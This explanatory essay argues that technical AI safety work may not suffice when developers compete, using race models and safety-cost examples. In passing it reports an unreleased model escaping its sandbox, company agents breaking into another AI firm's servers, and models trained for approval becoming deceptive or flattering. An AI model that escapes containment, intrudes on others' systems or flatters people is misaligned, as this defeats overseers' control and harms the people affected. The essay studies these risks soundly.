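# Why technical AI safety work may not suffice under competition, and what evaluation requirements and safety standards add

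## What is technical safety work, and what lies outside its reach?

Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes AI systems behave as intended, makes them harder to misuse, or exposes their faults. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions and examining a model's inner workings for signs of deception. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers company policy, law and agreements between governments.

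Much technical safety work takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. These companies compete with one another. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stretch of work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks, might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that line to support a broader warning that models may advance faster than the safeguards around them.

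### From training to release

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes six stages in turning such a model into a product. Developers gather and clean the training data. They pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. They join it to other software, such as a chat window or web search. Then they deploy it, and afterwards monitor and update it. The stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

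Developers can do safety work at nearly every stage of building and running a model. When cleaning the training data, they can remove texts that would teach the model about biological weapons. During post-training, they reward the answers that human raters prefer. They also attack their own model with trick requests and train it to resist them. Once the model is part of a larger system, they can add filters that check what users type and what the model produces. After release, they watch for abuse and close the accounts responsible.

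None of these methods is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues note that optimising a model heavily for human approval can make it deceptive or flattering, that some attacks defeat filters, and that users still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model it has built before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running tasks that a limited group inside the company had begun to use. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and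 then restored limited access. Some models are never released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses "Model 2", which Anthropic assessed but did not release. It scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Mowshowitz can only guess why Anthropic held it back, and suggests that it might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up others.

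Internal deployment matters because the public, and usually the government too, knows little about it, and because a rule triggered by public release would come too late for some of the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's own precautions in three phases. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests and closely monitors them. Once customers have access, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

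Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities, safeguards and behaviour before its release. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Outsiders may take part. OpenAI, for example, uses independent evaluations of particular risks, outside reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field.

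An evaluation is useful only if its result leads to action. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human guidance. That put Astra in the "Critical" category of OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Astra therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI itself wrote the policy, assessed the model and decided what the result would require.

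A safety standard is a written, checkable statement of what a developer must do or what a system must achieve. "Take reasonable care" would hardly qualify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, offers a better example. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). An inspector could easily check that the documents exist, but judging their quality is harder. Ideally they would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI treats them as an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that matching those industries' rigour will be difficult.

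### What safety costs

Safety cost is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer; researchers often call it the alignment tax. A content filter, for example, uses extra computing power. A sandbox limits the harm an AI agent can do by restricting its actions, including some useful ones. Extra testing delays the product. Not all safety work has a net cost. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to sell, so developers have good reason to do that work even if no one requires it.

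In the most visible recent sacrifice for safety, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two grounds for concern: early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents broke into the servers of another AI firm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a September pause in both training and testing of the most capable models. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it said so in a post that asks for rules on its rivals, and Constantin's article gives no figure. Still, a pause in training takes time, and rivals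 were not obliged to wait.

### Three questions

Discussions of AI safety often run together three questions that have different answers:

- Does a safe method exist?
- Does a given developer use it?
- Does every developer able to cause serious harm use it?

Technical safety research can show whether a method exists. For example, Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which filtering training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, though filters make mistakes and are hard to apply to very large datasets. More technical work should improve filtering.

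Whether a particular company then filters its data depends on its incentives. Filtering takes labour, and a crude filter may also remove ordinary biology that paying customers want. The company's reputation, its fear of lawsuits and regulators, and the convictions of its staff favour filtering. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* says there may be some profit motive for safe AI if the market or the threat of regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. This distortion is called competitive pressure, meaning the loss a developer expects if it takes more time or care than its rivals. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has filtered its data, because most developers disclose little about what they train on.

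A company's own calculation may also be wrong for everyone else because many harms from AI fall on people who are neither its makers nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report* includes the example of victims of fake intimate images made with an AI system. The hazard externality is the part of the risk created by a developer that falls on others and that the developer therefore does not count. As a result, a developer can be honest, and careful by its own standards, and still spend too little on safety.

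Universal use is harder still, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that five developers each run an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, and that a new method cuts this to 0.2% for any developer that adopts it. If nobody adopts it, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.6%. If all five do, it is 1%. If four adopt it and one refuses, the chance is 2.8%, and the one that refuses accounts for roughly 70% of it. If researchers then made the method perfect, so that the four adopters posed no risk, the total would fall only to 2%. It can fall further only if the fifth developer changes its behaviour, either because the method has become cheap enough to be worth adopting or because somebody requires it.

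Unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down or takes more care while its rivals remain unconstrained, can bring about that last change only by example. A common rule that binds every competing developer at once might bring it about. It would also reduce the disadvantage of being careful, since nobody could gain by skipping the step. OpenAI called for shared limits on AI capability in November 2026 for this reason. According to Constantin, its reasoning was that cautious developers need such rules to avoid being left behind. The proposal is not yet a rule, because it named no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits.

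The three questions affect one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if models replace each other twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research. The pace of competition therefore somewhat affects which safe methods exist when developers need them.

### Who competes, and for what

As of December 2026, the strongest models come from a few US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division also compete. Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are some months behind. High costs keep the leading group small. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

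A safety measure adopted by three US companies may leave out many others able to cause serious harm. Some developers, in China and elsewhere, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These benefit researchers and companies with small budgets, but the developer cannot recall them, other people can remove their safeguards more easily, and users can run them where nobody is monitoring. Abilities also spread through distillation, which means training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets other developers gain abilities cheaply, without paying for the original research or adopting the original developer's safety measures.

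Companies and governments compete for different things. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Companies also need enormous investment, which depends on investors believing that they are ahead or soon will be, and they offer ever-larger pay packages to compete for a small pool of researchers. Governments increasingly treat AI as a source of economic and strategic strength, and may hesitate to burden their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same.

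The competitors also see benefits in their rivalry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the same November post that proposed limits, OpenAI says that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Anyone who wants to restrain competition has to take those benefits into account.

### Necessary, and perhaps not sufficient

The more careful version of the claim about competition is that technical safety work is necessary but may not be sufficient.

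Technical safety work is necessary because no law can make a developer use a method that nobody has invented. A standard that requires the impossible will either stop all development or go unenforced. Current methods are far from complete. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

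Technical safety work may not be sufficient under competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the concern that developers may respond reasonably to their own circumstances and still produce a less safe result together. It cites game-theoretic models of AI races in support, but notes that how far those models apply to real companies depends on their assumptions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, participants who lagged behind an opponent were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, a simple game is limited evidence of how the board of an AI company would behave, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expressly rejects the idea that competition always reduces safety. Legal liability, coordination between developers, or the commercial value of a reliable system can each change the outcome.

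Some people doubt that anything beyond research is needed. *Against racing to AGI* responds to advocates of racing who take this view and see progress in alignment and safety research as the key to avoiding catastrophe. Others expect developers' self-interest to prevent much of the harm. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States because of the public and regulatory backlash that would follow.

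## Why would competing developers take less care than they would all prefer?

A small game with invented numbers shows how sensible choices can leave competitors with more risk than any of them wants. Two equally able developers, A and B, race to build a new AI system. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. Before the race, each decides whether to be careful or hasty. The winner's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 10% chance if it was hasty. A disaster leaves both developers with nothing. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 80% of the time.

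A developer's expected earnings are its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster follows, times 100:

- If both are careful, each expects 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49.
- If both are hasty, each expects 0.5 × 0.90 × 100 = 45.
- If only one is hasty, it expects 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 = 72, and its careful rival expects 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 = 19.6.

| A's earnings, B's earnings | B is careful | B is hasty |
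|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 49, 49 | 19.6, 72 |
| A is hasty | 72, 19.6 | 45, 45 |

Haste raises A's earnings from 49 to 72 if B is careful, and from 19.6 to 45 if B is hasty. A therefore earns more by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose haste, and each earns 45 instead of the 49 it would have earned if both had been careful. Each still wins half the time, but a disaster is five times as likely.

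Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers already know the odds exactly, so better information about the danger would not change their choices. An unenforced promise would not change them either, because A earns the most when B keeps its promise and A breaks its own.

### When a disaster costs more than the prize

The dilemma depends on how much a disaster hurts the developers. So far, they have only lost the prize. Suppose each also loses 1,000, whoever caused the disaster. If both are careful, each expects 49 − 20 = 29. If both are hasty, each expects 45 − 100 = −55. If only one is hasty, the chance of disaster is 8.4%, so the hasty developer expects −12 and the careful one −64.4.

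A developer that expects its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too (a payoff of 29, against −12 for haste). One that expects its rival to be hasty still does best by being hasty (−55, against −64.4 for care). Mutual care and mutual haste are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these odds, it arises when each developer would lose between about 360 and 1,590 in a disaster. Below that range, haste is the better choice whatever the rival does, and above it, care is.

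*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, applies this reasoning to the choice between building superintelligent AI and pausing. If doom is nine times as bad for a player as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the probability of doom reaches 10%. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, 1% is enough. The hard part is then assuring each side that the other has paused. One commenter objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing has much to gain personally from winning quickly, which would raise the threshold.

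Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic game, in which two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk losing all future profits whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing (deliberately limiting speed so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria. When the danger is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not on how they got there.

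Self-interest can therefore produce restraint, but not reliably in the middle range. In the example above, two hasty developers race even though each has an expected loss of 55. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found the same behaviour in a model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

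### Capability, enmity and information

Real developers differ in ability and can choose among many degrees of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model with both features. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

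A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that *n* teams all use the same safety level *s*, and one lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that value exceeds 1.

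In the formula, the risk depends on μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gives a team little advantage, so teams are careful. When μ is close to zero, teams can get ahead only by skimping, so they take almost no precautions.

Less enmity also makes the race safer. The two-developer game had an enmity of 1, because the loser got nothing even when the winner's system worked. If the loser instead received 80 when the winner's system worked, a developer facing a careful rival could expect 88.2 from being careful and 87.7 from being hasty, so two careful developers would each have a slight reason to stay careful. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

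Adding more teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When μ is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams choose complete safety, but five accept a 60% chance of disaster.

The model's most surprising result is that giving teams more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With the same two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability. It rises to 33% if each learns only its own capability, and to 42% if each learns both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, and two teams that know they are nearly equal have a stronger one. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a narrow lead means few precautions.

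These results have exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With both at 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk when capabilities are public and a 78% risk when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and μ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

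The finding about information also rests on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. In their model, two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut safety sharply, or that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is larger unless small leads nearly settle the race, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in most races. Where small leads do nearly settle the race, the results are still much as Armstrong and his co-authors predicted. To illustrate the effect of ignorance, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

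Openness has a further advantage when developers can respond to each other over time. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game watch each other and respond. Pacing is harder to sustain in that game when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Frontier developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to whether they should be open with each other about their capabilities. If so, secrecy about internal deployment would be a cause of racing as well as a problem for outsiders.

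### A collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, connected this kind of model to ordinary business incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define responsible development to include testing a system's safety and security, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Delay is especially damaging to a company if the first to market can lock in customers or secure scarce chips and researchers.

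Many industries face similar pressures without a collapse in safety. Drug companies, for example, also gain by reaching the market first. Askell and her co-authors think this is most likely because older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Customers avoid products with a bad record, courts award damages, and regulators impose penalties or keep unsafe products off the market. Customers, courts and regulators also influence AI developers, but less strongly. Customers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may misjudge it. Courts may struggle to trace a diffuse harm to one developer, and regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need.

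In those conditions, a company that cuts its safety work to go faster pushes its rivals down the expected ranking, which gives them reason to cut theirs too. If every company does this, the ranking ends up roughly where it began, but all their products are riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, since all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Cooperation here means only that the companies maintain an acceptable level of care, and they can still compete over everything else.

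They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** mutual defection is bad for everyone.

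The two-developer game shows why trust may not be enough. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. Care is worth 49*p* + 19.6(1 − *p*) to A, and haste is worth 72*p* + 45(1 − *p*). Haste is worth more at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will be careful. Suppose a regulator reliably fines a hasty developer 25. Haste is then worth 47 to A if B is careful and 20 if B is hasty, so A does better by being careful if *p* is above one in six. A fine below 23 would leave haste the better choice however much A trusted B, while a fine above 25.4 would make care the better choice even if A were certain that B would be hasty.

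The paper acknowledges that its analysis could be too gloomy. First movers do not always have an advantage, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first is worth little in AI, companies gain little by rushing. Companies also meet repeatedly, which lets them reward restraint and punish a lack of it, and their staff care about more than profit. However, the analysis could be too optimistic in treating defection as a decision, because a company may underinvest in safety simply because it has not foreseen the consequences.

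### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how large this effect might be. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three frontier developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The risk of catastrophe grows with capability and the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the future value of all three.

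The central quantity is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for instance, corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan asks how large the value of a month must be before a developer accepts the delay. The threshold for a racing developer has three parts.

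Money later is worth less than money now, so at a discount rate of 3% a year, a month's delay costs 0.25% of the prize's value. If a common rule delays all three developers together, that is the only cost, because one of them still wins the prize and each has the same chance as before. They would therefore accept any month of shared delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

The second part is the hazard externality. A developer that slows down alone bears the full loss from its delay but reduces only its own third of the total hazard. That reduction also protects its two rivals, but the developer does not count their survival as a benefit. To gain 0.25% for itself, it needs a month of delay that would be worth 0.75% if all three slowed down. The externality therefore adds 0.50 percentage points to the threshold.

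The rest comes from competition for the prize. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Starting from an even race, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points and its expected payoff by 2.5%. Because the developer's delay reduces only a third of the hazard, this loss must also be multiplied by three, giving 7.5%.

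The figures 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 add up to about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Many months of delay would be worthwhile if all three developers waited together, but each developer would refuse them if it had to wait alone.

In the baseline, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to about 6%. That rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If a rule may delay completion by no more than a year, the best one takes 30 months and leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

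### How much rests on the assumptions

The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the whole exercise as a scenario. Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, setting it so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. The 7.5% is therefore whatever discounting and the externality left unexplained. If a lead mattered half as much for winning the prize, racing would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk.

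Gan also ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Developers in a race still move much faster than they would jointly choose, but the gap is smaller and its causes change. The table shows what share of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule disappears when the contest is removed.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
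| Multiple of the common-rule threshold | 33 | 6.9 |
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by removing it after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply, so removing either one weakens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard reduction needs a reduction three times as large to offset any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. On average, the contest explains most of the gap at 75%, and the externality explains most of it at 25%.

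Measures that make being first less valuable should help the most if the contest dominates, while making developers pay for the danger they impose matters more if the externality does. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone are enough to push developers past the 50% research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10%. The surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to rely on the 91%.

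In the model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, no one could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's frontier and increase everyone's danger together. Developers would then slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Real open releases fall well short of this because they arrive late, companies hold some findings back, and foreign rivals read them too.

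### More developers

Adding developers raises the threshold in Gan's model, because each developer has more rivals from whom to win the prize and contributes a smaller share of the total hazard. The threshold is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the model's maximum. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

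Those figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, individual developers may slow down as their number grows. Total risk still increases in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms likewise shifts the industry as a whole towards speed. The model also suggests that government restrictions on computing power would not always make the race safer. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They increase the danger in a crowded field but reduce it when there are few firms, because firms that have something to lose spend part of the extra on safety.

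In most of the models, more competitors mean more risk, with exceptions such as the private-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*. A single developer would not necessarily be safe, because even without competitors it could be wrong about its own system, and it would still ignore harm to everyone outside the company.

### Losses that no developer counts

The claim that developers take less care than they would all prefer refers only to the developers' own preferences. Gan's common rule maximises their joint payoff, so the 8.3% threshold would be the same if a catastrophe also killed a million bystanders. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society.

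In the two-developer game, the public can lose far more from haste than the developers do. Suppose that a disaster costs the public 10,000, in the same units as the prize. Moving from mutual care to mutual haste then costs the two developers 8 in total and the public 800, on average. Even a perfect agreement between the developers would leave some of this problem in place. If a further precaution cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% and cost each developer 1, they would together pay 2 to raise their expected earnings by 1. They would therefore agree to skip it, even though it would save the public 100 on average.

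The hazard externality includes both the danger a developer imposes on its rivals and the danger it imposes on everyone else. Developers have a motive to agree among themselves to reduce the danger to one another, but much less motive to reduce the danger to everyone else, and liability law covers only some of that. Askell and colleagues point out that a harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to compensate for, and a company that can lose no more than it owns may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

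The companies that use AI can add to the problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. Where checking is slow and expensive, a firm can profit by deploying unverified work, while the risk of hidden errors spreads through the economy. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that a developer's customers will not always demand the care that the public would want.

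The payoffs in Gan's model also leave out consumers' gains from better AI, and a 69-month takeoff would delay any medicines or cheaper services the technology might bring. The pace that is best for the developers jointly could therefore be too fast or too slow for the public, depending on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people stand to gain in the meantime.

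## Could better safety research solve the problem by itself?

Technical safety work can make a system less likely to cause a disaster. It can also reduce how much time or performance a developer gives up by being careful. Competing developers respond differently to these two kinds of progress, as some variations on the two-developer game show. In the original game, a hasty developer beat a careful one 80% of the time. The winner had a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it had been hasty and a 2% chance if it had been careful. Both developers chose haste.

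### Safer haste and cheaper care

Suppose research halves the chance of disaster, to 5% for a hasty developer and 1% for a careful one. Two careful developers now expect 49.5 each, and two hasty ones 47.5. If only one is hasty, it expects 76 and its careful rival 19.8. Haste is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and the gain from it rises from 23 to 26.5 against a careful rival and from 25.4 to 27.7 against a hasty one. The gain rises because halving the risks lowers the risk from haste by five percentage points and the risk from care by only one. The research is still worth having, since the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 5% when both developers are hasty, but it makes their dilemma slightly worse.

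Suppose haste also reduces a developer's payoff by a fixed 26, perhaps through lost reputation. At the original probabilities, this loss slightly exceeds the gain from haste, so both developers are careful and the risk is 2%. After research halves the probabilities, the gain slightly exceeds the loss, so both become hasty and the risk rises to 5%. Each developer's expected payoff also falls, from 49 to 21.5.

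That reversal is possible only in a narrow range, when haste costs between 23 and 27.7, and it is certain only between 25.4 and 26.5. Below 23, the developers are hasty both before and after the research, and above 27.7 they can stay careful throughout. In both cases the risk halves. A big enough breakthrough would avoid the problem, because if research cut both probabilities more than fivefold, even a hasty developer would be safer than a careful one used to be.

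Finally, suppose research leaves the original probabilities alone but removes the speed penalty of care, so that each developer always wins half the time. A careful developer then expects 49 and a hasty one 45, whatever the rival does, so both choose care without having to trust each other. This still works if only a small speed penalty remains. Care is the better choice against any rival once a hasty developer's chance of beating a careful one falls to about 54%. If research has also halved the disaster probabilities, that chance must fall to about 52%, because haste is then less dangerous.

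| | Gain from haste if the rival is careful | Gain from haste if the rival is hasty | Both choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 23 | 25.4 | Haste | 10% |
| Risks halved | 26.5 | 27.7 | Haste | 5% |
| Original risks, haste costs 26 | −3 | −0.6 | Care | 2% |
| Risks halved, haste costs 26 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Haste | 5% |
| Original risks, care no slower | −4 | −4 | Care | 2% |

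Research that lowers the cost of safety changes the incentive to be careful, while research that only lowers the risk may leave that incentive unchanged or weaken it. Many methods do some of both. For example, a more accurate content filter stops more attacks and annoys fewer honest customers.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. In the standard example, which *Notes on risk compensation* takes from a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

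The essay shows that this can happen without any competition. In its model, a single AI developer chooses how capable a system to deploy. A more capable system is worth more if it works, but it is also more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safety work reduces the risk at each level of capability, so the developer deploys a more capable system. If the benefits of capability have no upper limit, and the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, it adds just enough capability to cancel out the safety gain. A developer that prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe deploys nothing while AI is very dangerous. Safety work may lead it to start deploying, which raises the risk from zero.

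Early safety improvements in aviation increased the total number of crashes, because hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, because airlines and passengers have little to gain from reckless flying. In stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race, there is especially strong evidence that drivers respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. A frontier AI developer chasing a lead looks more like the racing driver than the airline, although the essay leaves open how large this effect is in AI.

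Rivalry adds to the effect, because one side's decision to take a risk puts pressure on the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more.

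In one worked example, the states are only moderately hostile and one is ahead. If each attempt to use the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both may be willing to wait, and to use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore end their restraint. The overall risk is lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that neither state will use it.

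Safety research is more likely to help when states are more hostile, because hostile states use their most dangerous versions anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial advance until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it. They do not think sharing safety research is always harmful. Their model concerns military and political rivalry, whereas a company launching a product also has to consider customers and courts.

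A related model, which Trager and Dafoe developed with others, lets developers trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version, explains that competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The exception is a developer already so reckless that increasing performance further would be prohibitively expensive, so safety improvements always reduce its risk. A breakthrough increases risk only under restrictive assumptions, a case Modeling Cooperation calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Together with the narrow range in the two-developer game, this suggests that competition is more likely to waste part of a safety gain than to turn it into a loss.

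### How much of the gain survives

Gan's model of three racing developers, described earlier, can be used to roughly estimate the waste. In the model, a year of safety research using 5% of computing power cuts the hazard at every later capability level by nearly two-thirds.

Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share gives 4.1%. One reason for the gap is that Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The other is that the developers race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. Gan imposes the safety share on the developers, so the result doesn't show whether they would choose it themselves.

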